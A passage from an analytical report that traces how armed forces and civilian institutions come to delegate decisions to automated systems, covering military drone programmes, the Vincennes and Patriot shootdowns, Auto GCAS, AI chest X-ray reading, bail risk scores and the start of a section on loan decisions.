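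The evidence of motive is much weaker. The most direct evidence is a Boeing employee's remark that the drone had looked too good and threatened sales of the F-22 and F-35 fighters. But Boeing had built the drone, and the remark is about the Air Force leaving the joint program in 2006, which official accounts attribute to the two services needing different aircraft.

The Navy also had practical reasons to prefer a tanker. Carriers were using strike fighters to refuel other fighters, so a tanker would free those aircraft for combat and extend the fighters' range. A tanker was also a less risky way to learn to handle drones on a crowded deck. The X-47B had proved able to land and refuel, but not to find and hit targets inside defended airspace.

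The main argument about strike drones was over communications. Sceptics said that an enemy would jam the link to distant controllers, so a pilot had to be nearby to supervise. Spataro and colleagues answer that in some studies groups of drones stayed effective after losing up to 90 per cent of their communications. This shows that the drones could keep fighting, but if the link fails, nobody can veto an attack, and a level 3 drone becomes a level 4 drone. A commander could reasonably object to that even with no interest in preserving the role of fighter pilots.

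Members of Congress wanted a more ambitious aircraft and complained when they got a tanker. Gates had got more Predators because the aircraft already existed and commanders in two wars were asking for it. No war was creating similar demand for a carrier strike drone.

### Apaches and Shadows

In trials in Iraq in 2006, before the Army paired Apache helicopters with Shadow drones, a task force called ODIN helped Apaches find roadside bombs and the people planting them. The brigade commander reported higher success rates, counting a mission as successful if it killed the enemy without American casualties. Steckler (2026), in *Army Aviation's Wasted Decade*, attributes the result to soldiers' flexibility in modifying the drones as they went along, for instance by equipping some to relay radio messages beyond the reach of ground towers. One battalion commander told Breaking Defense that drones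 later helped his Apache crews in Afghanistan in about 60 per cent of missions in which they fired directly at a target.

The Army started the 2014 programme because it was retiring its Kiowa scout helicopter and needed something else to scout ahead for the Apaches. Shephard Media's *Shadows and Apaches team for Iraq ops* reports that the Army chose the Shadow because it was familiar, available and cheaper than the armed Gray Eagle drone, and that it planned to have ten units eventually.

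The Shadow was slow to launch and needed a runway, which the Army sometimes had to build. It was also as loud as a lawnmower, a problem for helicopter crews training to move undetected. Badly placed antennas made it hard to connect the drone to the Apache's cockpit, and the crews were already busy.

The Apache pilots and drone operators were as poorly matched as their aircraft. The pilots had been through flight school, and some had decades of experience. The drone operators were enlisted soldiers with less training and lower pay, and they also had to do the menial chores that came with their rank. The two groups trained at opposite ends of the country. When a Shadow drone crashed, the unit held almost the same investigation as it would for the crash of a helicopter with people aboard, so crews had little reason to experiment.

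Steckler says the programme continued until 2025, although units had begun leaving their Shadows at home, because senior officers blamed poor results on weak leadership or lack of effort and junior officers learned to report progress. In 2021 Steckler's squadron won the award for the best Army aviation battalion, largely for its work on pairing Apaches with Shadows. It was the first to qualify Apache and Shadow crews together at the highest level of gunnery, but only in an exercise arranged around the Shadow's limits. The Army called the Shadow "not capable" on a modern battlefield when it retired the drone, according to AviationPros' *Fort Carson Apache Pilots Collaborate with Gray Eagle Drones*.

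Steckler's is one insider's account, though it is credible partly because it reflects badly on the author's own unit. It also shows that career incentives can help a bad idea persist. Officers in these squadrons had a reason to master the official way of fighting, and they earned awards for it. Forecasters should be wary of treating exercise results and unit qualifications as evidence of reliance, and should give more weight to what units take to war.

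### Two weeks to approve a drone

Ukraine's most common attack drone is a small aircraft whose pilot wears goggles that show the view from its camera. It usually costs less than $1,000 and carries explosives into the target. Even in Ukraine, senior leaders resisted these drones at first, and later resisted models controlled through a trailing fibre-optic cable, which cannot be jammed. Steckler, citing the defence analyst Olena Kryzhanivska, explains that both types looked too crude. Russia gained an early advantage, and Ukrainian units at the front overrode these doubts by demanding the drones, which they needed to avoid losing more ground.

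Before 2022, Ukraine took one to two years on average to test and approve an unmanned system. It has since cut this to as little as two weeks. It could do this because the drones are cheap and rejecting a bad one has only small consequences. One soldier told Steckler, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it."

*Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026) describes the rest of Ukraine's system. Charities raise money from civilians and can meet a unit's request within days. The government programme Brave1 moves commercial technology into combat within weeks. Software developers work close to the units and update their products under fire. Ruzic thinks other countries could copy some of these methods but not the whole system, because people accept the risks only when their country's survival is at stake.

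Ukraine set aside about €30 billion to buy nine million drones in 2026, according to the November edition of Kryzhanivska's *Ukraine Drone Brief* (2026).

Approval became much faster than training. Soldiers say a new drone pilot needs about three months to become minimally effective. More complicated aircraft take longer. The United States agreed in May 2023 to let Ukraine have F-16 fighters, and experienced Ukrainian pilots began training soon afterwards. The first jets arrived in August 2024, but they made little difference for several more months, during which some crashed.

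### Replicator's thousands

The Pentagon launched its Replicator programme in 2023, when it could already see what cheap drones were doing in Ukraine. It promised several thousand autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months but had delivered only hundreds by the August 2025 deadline. Most were Switchblades, which cost about $100,000 each and had struggled against Russian jamming.

Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, strongly supported Replicator but gave it no budget of its own because she hoped to avoid new bureaucracy. Two officials who worked on it told Steckler that this backfired. The services paid for it, so they insisted on their usual contracts, and a committee of their officers chose the aircraft. Separate offices then managed the Switchblade and its munition. American factories could not have built drones on a Ukrainian scale in any case, because the United States depends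 on China for batteries and other parts.

The case counts against a simple version of Posen's theory, because a civilian leader set a deadline and the services still controlled the result. But the United States can also field drones quickly. In the summer of 2025 SpektreWorks, a firm with perhaps 15 employees, won a $30 million contract for an attack drone called LUCAS, copied from Iran's Shahed. American forces were using it in combat against Iran less than a year later. It is unclear how many the firm can make, so LUCAS is better evidence about how fast the Pentagon can field a design than about mass production.

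Training would also have limited Replicator. The Army's new three-week course in attack drones runs six times a year, and one class in August 2025 had 28 soldiers. At that rate, the course would train about 170 people a year, though other schools teach drone flying too. Ukraine trained almost 300 times as many pilots in 2025.

### Who chooses the target

In Ukraine, people still choose the targets, but the use of AI to help fly drones has spread quickly. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, charges about $300 for a module that keeps a drone on course to its target after jamming cuts its link to the pilot. Steckler cites a CSIS estimate from March 2025 that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones reaching their target from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Ruzic reports that the Bumblebee, another drone with this ability, had flown more than 1,000 combat missions by the spring of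 2025 and has flown thousands since.

Pilots may have accepted the software so readily partly because it leaves the decision to attack with them. One analyst still attributes at least 80 per cent of a mission's success to the pilot's skill. Swarming, in which drones coordinate among themselves, has advanced less, and in January 2026 the head of The Fourth Law called the state of the technology "overstated".

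Late in 2026 there were signs, mostly on the Russian side, that this might be changing. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that on 2 December Russia struck Kyiv with drones that used an autonomous guidance system. Some Russian designs can find, select and strike a target with no operator, using a computer that costs about $100. A drone used this way is at level 4.

The drones over Kyiv may not have chosen their own targets. Autonomous guidance can also mean that a drone finds its way without satellite navigation to a place a person selected before launch. The Ukrainian analyst Ivan Luzghin thinks Russia flew 60 to 65 jet-powered drones at Kyiv in daylight over 48 hours partly to calibrate cameras that guide the final approach. If he is right, Russia was still testing the technology rather than relying on it.

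Claims about the Lancet, an earlier Russian attack drone, need similar care. Ruzic writes that Russian weapons select targets without meaningful human review, but in the January 2026 strike that Ruzic describes in most detail, the Lancet did not search for its own target. A reconnaissance drone found a Ukrainian anti-aircraft gun and sent the gun's coordinates to the Lancet.

There is still pressure to remove the operator, and it also affects Ukraine's defences. In November 2026 new restrictions on Starshield, an American military satellite service, disrupted the Ukrainian drones that intercept Russian ones. After three days, every mission that used the service had reportedly failed. An interceptor that could complete an interception without an operator would not have this weakness, and its targets have nobody aboard. On 6 December Mykhailo Drapatyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, said that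 his forces were shooting down 80 per cent of Russia's jet-powered drones and that the remaining 20 per cent was still "a bloody awful situation" (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*). A commander in that position has good reason to try anything that might stop the rest.

### Dates for five programmes

| Programme | First convincing demonstration | Formal authorisation | Routine reliance |
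|---|---|---|---|
| Predator patrols | Late 2001, in Afghanistan | 2006 (plan for 21 patrols) | 2008 |
| Carrier strike drone | 2013, for landing only | None; cancelled in 2015 | None |
| Apache and Shadow | 2006, in Iraq | 2014 | None; ended in 2025 |
| Small attack drones in Ukraine | Early in the full-scale war, from 2022 | Model by model, in as little as two weeks | By 2025 |
| Replicator | From 2022, by others in Ukraine | 2023 | None by August 2025 |

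Only the Predator and Ukraine's small drones have a third date, when militaries came to rely on them routinely. The Predator took about seven years to reach that point and Ukraine's small drones took at most three, both in wartime. All the dates are for using drones, not for letting them choose their own targets. By late 2026, Ukraine did not yet routinely rely on drones to do that.

War made forces adopt useful drones and drop the others much faster than exercises had. American units left their Shadow drones behind while fighting in the Middle East, so war alone does not explain which programmes succeeded.

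### Steckler's eight barriers

Steckler sorts the obstacles to military AI into eight groups and asks which would remain in a total war between the United States and an equal such as China. The last column gives Steckler's judgments.

| Barrier | Example | In a total war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Small drones cannot carry the computers that the best recognition software needs | More money and talent, but the hardest problems may remain |
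| Cultural inertia | Army aviators treated drones as accessories to helicopters | Strong at first, then gives way |
| Bureaucratic processes | Replicator had to use the services' usual contracts | Speed up quickly |
| Political obstacles | Congress repeatedly stopped the Air Force retiring its Global Hawk drones | Among the first to fall |
| Industrial challenges | American drone makers depend on Chinese parts | Output rises, but the worst shortages last |
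| Testing and evaluation | The Navy's Fire Scout helicopter drone flew in 2013 but was not cleared for operations until 2019 | Faster, with a minimum standard of safety |
| Integration | Units received Replicator drones without doctrine for using them | Remains difficult |
| Oversight | Commanders must approve the use of force | Some steps speed up, but commanders keep their authority |

Steckler expects most of these barriers to stay high in a limited war. The Predator's history suggests this is too pessimistic when the machine already works and an officer still makes the decision. The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan did not threaten the survival of the United States, yet the number of drone patrols nearly doubled in about two years.

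The evidence from Ukraine supports Steckler on oversight. Ukraine has been fighting for its survival since 2022 and has overcome much of its cultural and bureaucratic resistance, but people still choose the targets. This may be because humans still outperform the available fully autonomous systems, in which case it could change quickly once those systems improve. Commanders may also want to keep the decision. Ukraine's experience cannot distinguish between these explanations until a drone can pick targets as well as a trained pilot.

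The rules of engagement, which set out when forces may fire, would be better evidence of that change than the number of pilots. Ukraine could launch many more drones with the same number of pilots because machines had taken over the decision to attack, or because better flying software let one person send out several drones and approve each attack. Steckler finds that the United States has no rules of engagement written for autonomous systems, and that it isn't even settled whether a machine can act in self-defence.

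## Weapons and aircraft that already act without asking

People still choose the targets for Ukraine's drones, but some much older machines can act without human approval. Warship guns, the Patriot missile system and a safety system in fighter jets have all taken over decisions that trained people used to make. None of them depends on modern AI, but they are closer precedents for delegation than carriers, tanks or piloted drones because the machine makes the decision itself.

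### Automatic defence at sea

A missile flying low over the water may come into view only a minute or two before it hits a ship. The US Navy's last defence against such missiles is the Phalanx, a fast-firing gun with its own radar, which the Navy began fitting to ships in 1980. In automatic mode, the gun finds an incoming missile, aims and fires, unless the crew has set it to hold fire. Officers had little reason to object, since no sailor could aim a gun well enough to stop a missile.

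Aegis, which entered service in 1983, is a system of radar, computers and missiles. It tracks many aircraft at once and labels them using rules that the crew has entered. It can fire automatically at targets that meet such rules, but normally a person decides whether to fire. On the cruiser Vincennes in 1988, only the captain and the tactical action officer, who runs the battle on the captain's behalf, could release weapons, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). One of the ship's rules labelled unknown aircraft as "assumed enemy" if they flew at 1,150 to 2,200 knots.

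A weapon's mode is therefore only part of the evidence about delegation. On the day the Vincennes shot down an airliner, its one working Phalanx was in automatic mode with hold fire on, so it could not shoot until someone released the hold. Such caution also has risks. In May 1987 the frigate Stark had its Phalanx on standby when two Iraqi missiles hit the ship and killed 37 sailors. Investigators listed that attack among the influences on the captain of the Vincennes.

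### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Flight 655, an Airbus, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that the Iranian military also used. The plane climbed along its assigned route towards Dubai and transmitted a civilian code. Seven minutes after takeoff, the Vincennes shot it down with two missiles, killing all 290 people aboard.

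The ship's data tapes show that Aegis tracked the flight correctly. The crew's mistakes began when an operator left a device that reads aircraft transponders pointed at the airfield for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away. The device picked up a military code, probably from an aircraft on the ground, and the operator announced that the approaching plane was an F-14 fighter. A sailor checked the airline schedule but did not find the flight. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes this partly to a difference in time zones, a dark room and the flight's late departure.

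Another operator then reported several times that the plane was descending towards the ship, when it was climbing steadily. The captain's air-warfare adviser had the correct altitude on a screen in front of him but did not look at it. He told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". The large displays Captain Will Rogers was watching could not show altitude. Rogers was also directing the fight with the gunboats, and had less than four minutes between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. Navy medical experts suggested that the operators had unconsciously fitted the data to what they expected to see, which the experts called "scenario fulfillment".

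The investigators thought Rogers might not have fired if the system's data had been his only source. Senior reviewers disagreed about how much the false altitude reports mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff doubted that it was decisive, because the plane was still approaching from a military airfield during a battle and had not answered repeated warnings. Crist's view seems somewhat stronger. Rogers had permission to fire at 20 miles but waited because the plane was not giving off the electronic signals of an attacker. A report that it was climbing might have made him wait longer.

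Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, so *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) goes too far in saying that it correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this. The crew did ignore correct data about altitude and transponder codes. But automatic firing might not have saved the airliner either. The regional headquarters had told ships to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", and a system with orders to fire on that label would have treated the airliner as a target.

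*The Vincennes incident* considers another possible cause of the false altitude reports, a mix-up between the computer's track numbers for Flight 655 and another aircraft. The official investigators had found no such mix-up in the data link between ships. If there was one, the operator may have been reading the other aircraft's real descent, and the system's design would share the blame.

### Patriot's automatic mode

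Patriot, the US Army's main defence against missiles and aircraft, has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each launch (level 2). In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it (level 3). The crew sets the mode but normally needs an Air Force controller's permission to engage. In 2003, there was an exception for self-defence.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, describes how crews came to rely on the system's automatic mode. Patriot's engineers adapted that mode from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, among friendly aircraft, where mistakes are more likely. When the Army fielded it in January 1984, official guidance was not to use the automatic mode.

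The Army first used the Patriot missile system in combat in 1991, against Iraqi Scud missiles. Intercepting a ballistic missile is too fast and complicated for an operator to control each step. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no accidents, and the Army became confident in the system. It then gave operators less training and put less experienced crews in charge. Hawley warned of the danger in an unpublished paper in 1992, without effect.

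### Two friendly aircraft in 2003

On 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's computer classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and showed it coming straight at the battery. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes a series of failures. The Tornado's transponder was not answering, probably because of a power fault that gave its crew no warning. The battery had not loaded the codes for a backup check. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only through another battery's radio. The computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile covered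 models used worldwide, not just those Iraq might have. The Army had also trained its crews to react quickly and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the plane as its path changed. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation found no negligence.

Commanders responded by keeping launchers on standby so that somebody could take a second look before they fired, but left the system in automatic mode. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile on the screen. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them, but because the system was in automatic mode, the order caused it to fire. Hawley thinks the interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The pilot died. An Army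 board recommended a reprimand for the officer, who could still have stopped the interceptor in flight. Hawley thinks that was unfair, and the design seems more to blame, since an order to prepare had the same effect as an order to fire.

Patriot was also very successful in that war. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot batteries had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended and destroyed at least eight. But coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in the same period, so Patriot radars may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times.

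Suppose there were *N* = 2 million such observations and the system wrongly fired at one in a million (*f* = 0.000001). With *T* = 9 real missiles, the share of firings at friendly aircraft is *Nf*/(*T* + *Nf*) = 2/11, or 18 per cent. This matches Hawley's count of two mistakes in 11 engagements. A test that flew thousands of friendly aircraft past Patriot could easily have found no errors, even though nearly one firing in five was a mistake. The calculation matters for any weapon that has to pick out a few enemies among many friends or civilians.

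The board recommended more control by operators. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that an Army briefing had already called for manual operation and acknowledged that the system had identified aircraft unreliably in exercises. After the second incident, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Similar limits were still in force in 2017. The Army added cases like these to its training but, by Hawley's account, barely lengthened the courses, and crews still made similar mistakes in tests. Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, even if the rules require human control, which is effective delegation.

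The Vincennes crew in 1988 disregarded correct data, while the Patriot crews in 2003 acted on false data. Telling crews to trust the machine more would have helped on the Vincennes but made the Patriot shootings more likely. A quick, independent check would have helped in all three cases. The Vincennes had one on the adviser's screen, but the battery that shot down the Tornado could not see the wider air picture.

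### Thirty years to a five-g climb

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, stops fighter pilots from flying into the ground. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot does nothing, the system rolls the plane upright, pulls it into a climb at five times the force of gravity, and gives back control. The pilot can override it at any time.

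Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes a student who passed out during a hard turn in an F-16. The jet fell from an altitude of more than three miles to below 4,400 feet while the instructor could only shout over the radio. Then an automatic system pulled it out of the dive. The system was acting at level 4 for those few seconds because the unconscious pilot could not veto it.

Engineers at the Air Force and NASA began developing the system in the mid-1980s, and Shapiro reports that it worked by the early 1990s. The Air Force nevertheless halted the programme because of a study of accidents. In 2003 Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, found that the study did not relate the accidents to the number of hours flown. He redid the analysis and found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too slowly or passed out, not because of combat or mechanical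 failure. He calculated that each dollar spent on the system would save $65 worth of aircraft. In tests that ended in 2010, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. The Air Force began installing it in F-16s in September 2014, and Air Force Magazine reports that it saved two pilots within four months.

ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of slides from a society of air safety investigators, refers to pilots' "fierce resistance" to it despite the lives it might save. According to the Service to America Medals, an awards programme for federal employees, pilots did not want to give up control and feared false alarms. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and a sudden climb could ruin an attack or expose the plane to enemy fire.

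The fear of false alarms was reasonable. In *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria* (1998), Huffman, Skoog and colleagues, who were developing the technology, identified excessive warnings as the main weakness of existing systems. Pilots quickly learned to ignore the warnings.

The designers answered with three rules in strict order: do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions. Saving the pilot comes last because pilots can switch off a system that annoys them. The share of crashes prevented is roughly the share the system can prevent multiplied by the share of flying time for which pilots leave it on. If a version that reacted early could prevent every crash, but pilots turned it off half the time, it would prevent 50 per cent. A version that waited until the last moment and could prevent 98 per cent, the figure the Air Force Research Laboratory gives for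 Auto GCAS, would do much better if pilots always left it on. Waiting also means that the system takes over only when an attentive pilot would already have pulled up.

Pilots were only one cause of the delay. NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, reports that early data storage was not good enough to put the system in operational aircraft, and that savings finally convinced the Pentagon. Funding ran out at one point, and the programme's champion at NASA, Mark Skoog, got Sweden to support it. The system entered service about ten years after Mapes made his case. The pilots' objections also improved the design.

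Waiting cost lives, though it is hard to say how many. The Air Force had 34 F-16 crashes of this type from 1992 to 2004, with 24 deaths (Fabara 2012, *Keeping the warfighter safe*). A system that prevented 98 per cent of them might have saved 23 people, but only if every F-16 had carried it from 1992, which the storage problem probably made impossible. The system's first save changed many pilots' minds about it. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since 2014. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, counts 13 pilots and 12 aircraft in *Auto GCAS*.

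### Why pilots kept landing by hand

Four conditions recur in these cases. People had too little time to act, the task was narrow enough to test, the purpose was defensive, and somebody could override the machine. Automatic landing on aircraft carriers helps show which matter most.

A Navy jet first landed itself on a carrier in 1957, and the equipment reached the fleet in the 1960s. The task is narrow and easy to test, it harms nobody, and the pilot can take over. Yet for decades most pilots continued to land by hand. They needed to stay in practice in case the equipment failed on a dark night. They also had a professional reason, since landing on a carrier is the skill that sets naval pilots apart and squadrons grade every landing. Since the mid-2010s, pilots have readily accepted software that steadies the jet during the approach but leaves them flying it.

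Landing does not meet the condition of too little time, because a trained pilot can land the plane without help. Auto GCAS acts only when the pilot has failed to, so it never takes over from a pilot who is doing the job properly. Professionals seem much more willing to delegate what they cannot do than what they do well and take pride in.

| Decision | Too little time for a person | Narrow and testable | Defensive | Override | Outcome |
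|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx against missiles | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Accepted |
| Patriot against ballistic missiles | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes, but briefly | Accepted, then restricted |
| Patriot against anti-radiation missiles | About a minute | No, aircraft can look similar | Yes | Yes, but crews had learned to trust the system | Accepted, then restricted |
| Auto GCAS | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if conscious | Accepted after about 30 years |
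| Automatic carrier landing | No | Yes | Harmless | Yes | Avoided for decades |

The conditions are a better guide to when delegation is wise than to when it happens. Because Patriot had succeeded against Scuds, the Army trusted it to operate among friendly aircraft, which is a different and much harder task. The US directive on autonomous weapons makes defensive weapons easier to approve, but Patriot's defensive purpose did not make it safe. An override may do more to reassure people than to prevent accidents, since an officer had a few seconds to use one before Patriot shot down the F/A-18.

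Five cases are too few to show that all four conditions are necessary, but the conditions do distinguish between some of the decisions that armies may soon delegate. Shooting down attack drones meets all four wherever few friendly aircraft are flying. Choosing which buildings to bomb usually meets only the last, because a staff has time to think, the task is hard to test, and the purpose is to attack. If armies let software choose which buildings to bomb as early as they let it shoot down drones, these precedents will have been a poor guide.

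| System | First convincing demonstration | Formal authorisation | Routine reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx | 1970s, in trials | 1980 | 1980s as a last defence, though often with hold fire on |
| Aegis, for tracking | 1970s, in trials | 1983 | By 1988; no clear date for automatic firing |
| Patriot, automatic mode | 1991, against Scuds | 1991, despite the guidance of 1984 | By 2003, then restricted |
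| Auto GCAS | Early 1990s on test aircraft; 2010 in final tests | 2014 | By 2016, on more than 600 F-16s |
| Automatic carrier landing | 1957 | 1960s | None for decades |

The lag from demonstration to authorisation ranges from almost nothing for Patriot to more than 20 years for Auto GCAS. Patriot already had an automatic mode before the war that created a need for it, so crews only had to flip a switch. Much military AI will be similar, because a system that recommends targets may need only a change of settings to act on them.

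## Doctors, judges, lenders and welfare agencies

Crews let the Phalanx gun fire by itself because no sailor could aim fast enough. Doctors, judges, loan officers and caseworkers usually have time to think, so handing over their decisions depends more on cost, accuracy and authority than on speed. Radiologists still sign nearly all their reports, and judges treat risk scores as advice. Mortgage lenders let software decide most applications. Some welfare agencies took caseworkers out of the decisions and later had to refund people they had charged.

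### Meehl's formulas

In 1954 Paul Meehl, an American psychologist who also treated patients, published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. The book compared having an expert weigh up the facts about a person with having a clerk put the same facts into a formula. Meehl found about twenty studies, on questions such as whether a prisoner would break parole. In all but one, the formula did at least as well as the experts. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 such comparisons. The formula was clearly ahead in 63 and the experts in 8, and the other 65 were roughly ties.

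Formulas do well mainly because they are consistent. Experts often know which facts matter but weigh them differently from one day to the next.

Meehl also described the best case for overruling a formula. Suppose it gives a 90 per cent chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the professor has just broken a leg. Anyone who knows this should ignore the formula. But experts think they have found such an exception much more often than they have.

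In 1972, Tim de Dombal's team in Leeds tested a computer on 304 patients with acute abdominal pain. The computer's diagnosis was right in about 92 per cent of cases, and the most senior doctor's in about 80 per cent. Hospitals still left diagnosis to doctors. Doctors had to record symptoms on a structured form for the computer to work, so it added to their work while reducing their authority. Many clinicians also thought it wrong to treat a patient as a number, and people tend to lose faith in a formula once they see it fail, which is one form of algorithm aversion.

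### Who reads chest X-rays

Image-recognition software collects the facts itself, so it could replace more of a doctor's work than Meehl's formulas could. Regulators already allow a few systems to report without a doctor. In 2018 American regulators authorised IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes. ChestLink, which reads chest X-rays, was cleared in the EU in 2022 (The Verge Today, *Autonomous X-ray-analyzing AI is cleared in the EU*). According to its maker, Oxipit, ChestLink reports only the images it classifies as normal with high confidence and leaves the rest to the hospital's radiologists (*What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?*).

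That caution limits how much work ChestLink can take over. In a test on 1,529 patients, it caught 99.1 per cent of the abnormal X-rays, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports*. But it could safely have reported only 7.8 per cent of all the images by itself, according to HealthITAnalytics' *AI Could Safely Automate Some X-ray Interpretation*. That is about 120 images, or 28 per cent of the 429 normal ones. To miss so few abnormal X-rays, it had to send most of the normal ones to a radiologist too.

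Newer generative systems write the whole report. In a study covered by AuntMinnie's *Radiologists deem AI x-ray reports clinically acceptable*, radiologists accepted 88.4 per cent of the AI's reports and 89.2 per cent of those written by radiologists, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI's reports were less likely to be usable without revision. ReachMD's *Clinical Validation Of Generative AI For Chest Radiograph Reporting* (2026) adds that the AI's reports identified more of the serious abnormalities but raised more false alarms. Most of the chest radiologists surveyed did not think the AI's reports were reliable enough to replace those written by radiologists.

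The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) held a debate on autonomous X-ray reading by AI in December 2025. Warren Gefter, a retired professor of radiology, called fully autonomous reading "a pipe dream for the foreseeable future", as Klenske reported in the society's bulletin. Carey reports in *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?* that another chest radiologist pointed out that no pathologist rechecks an automated white blood cell count. The comparison is fair for simple findings, but a blood count has a correct answer that a laboratory can check. Researchers mostly judge X-ray reports by asking other radiologists, so radiologists set the standard for AI that could take over their own work.

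Eun Kyoung Hong, who also spoke in the debate, gave a stronger reason for caution. Hong compared four generative models and, according to RSNA, found that between 28 and 67 per cent of their reports were acceptable, depending on the model, and between 5 and 55 per cent contained invented findings. These results are a good argument for testing every product before use, but a weaker one for rejecting a product that has passed.

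Some of the resistance is about who may do the work. AuntMinnieEurope reported that at a European congress in March 2026, a speaker named Gleeson warned against letting "other people using AI" report X-rays with no national training body, exam or audit. Gleeson compared them to physician associates, who do some of a doctor's work in Britain with less training. This kind of objection protects radiologists' jobs, but it also concerns missing safeguards, and a government could answer it by creating the exam and audit.

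Hospitals gain only modestly from AI as long as a radiologist has to check each image. A 2026 study described in EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy* found that AI help made radiologists faster at reading chest X-rays but no more accurate.

### Judges and bail scores

In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant can go home before trial and on what conditions. Many courts give the judge a score that predicts whether the defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 of these decisions, made by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The software used the defendant's age, record and charges, and recommended detaining the riskiest 16 per cent. The judges overruled 54 per cent of its recommendations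 to detain and 12 per cent of its recommendations to release.

It is hard to tell who was right, because nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released. Judges sat in rotation, so each saw a similar mix of defendants. Some released nearly everyone below a given risk score, which showed roughly how often such people reoffend or miss court. The researchers extrapolated from these judges to estimate the result of releasing everyone below that score.

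They then compared each judge with the software at the same release rate, so that a judge did not look worse just for being lenient. A judge's discretion did harm if a larger share of the released defendants offended or missed court than would have done so had the software chosen the same number to release. On average, discretion raised that share by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the software, and nearly 70 per cent would have done better by overruling it at random.

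The other 10 per cent did better than the software. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, which the software did not consider. They were the few judges who could recognise what Meehl called a broken leg, a fact missing from the formula that justifies overriding it. The weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. They were also more likely to detain low-risk people just after hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

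A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, was less favourable to the algorithm. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 hearings, in about half of which the judge saw a score and a recommendation. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30 per cent of cases when the judge had not seen it and in 24.5 per cent when the judge had. Seeing the recommendations did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. Following the recommendations alone would have produced worse results than the judge did, largely because they called for cash bail for too many people who would have stayed out of trouble.

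The two studies are compatible, because a score can rank defendants well by risk and still lead to recommendations that are too harsh. The first study tested how well software ranks defendants, with the number released held constant. The second tested the recommendations as written, including the point at which they switched from release to bail.

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 9,855 cases in Utah, in which judges were harsher than the score. When judges saw the recommendation, 46.1 per cent of all cases ended in cash bail although the score favoured release, and only 18 per cent ended in release as recommended. So judges rejected about 72 per cent of the recommendations to release. They would have disagreed with about 80 per cent if they had not seen the recommendations.

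Judges' fear of blame explains some of this. If a released defendant commits a murder, the newspapers name the judge, but hardly anyone hears about a person detained unnecessarily. The economist Albright studied a natural experiment in which judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. A recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in borderline cases, apparently because the judge could share the blame for a mistake. McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?* that decisions changed even though the predictions of risk had not. Fear of blame can also lead judges to follow harsher recommendations. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges up for re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote, then went back to normal.

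### How loan officers lost the decision

Lenders have scored applicants for consumer credit since at least the 1970s, and the first modern FICO score, a general rating of how reliably someone repays, appeared in 1989. In the early 1990s, mortgage underwriters, the staff who decide whether a loan is safe, still judged most applications by hand.

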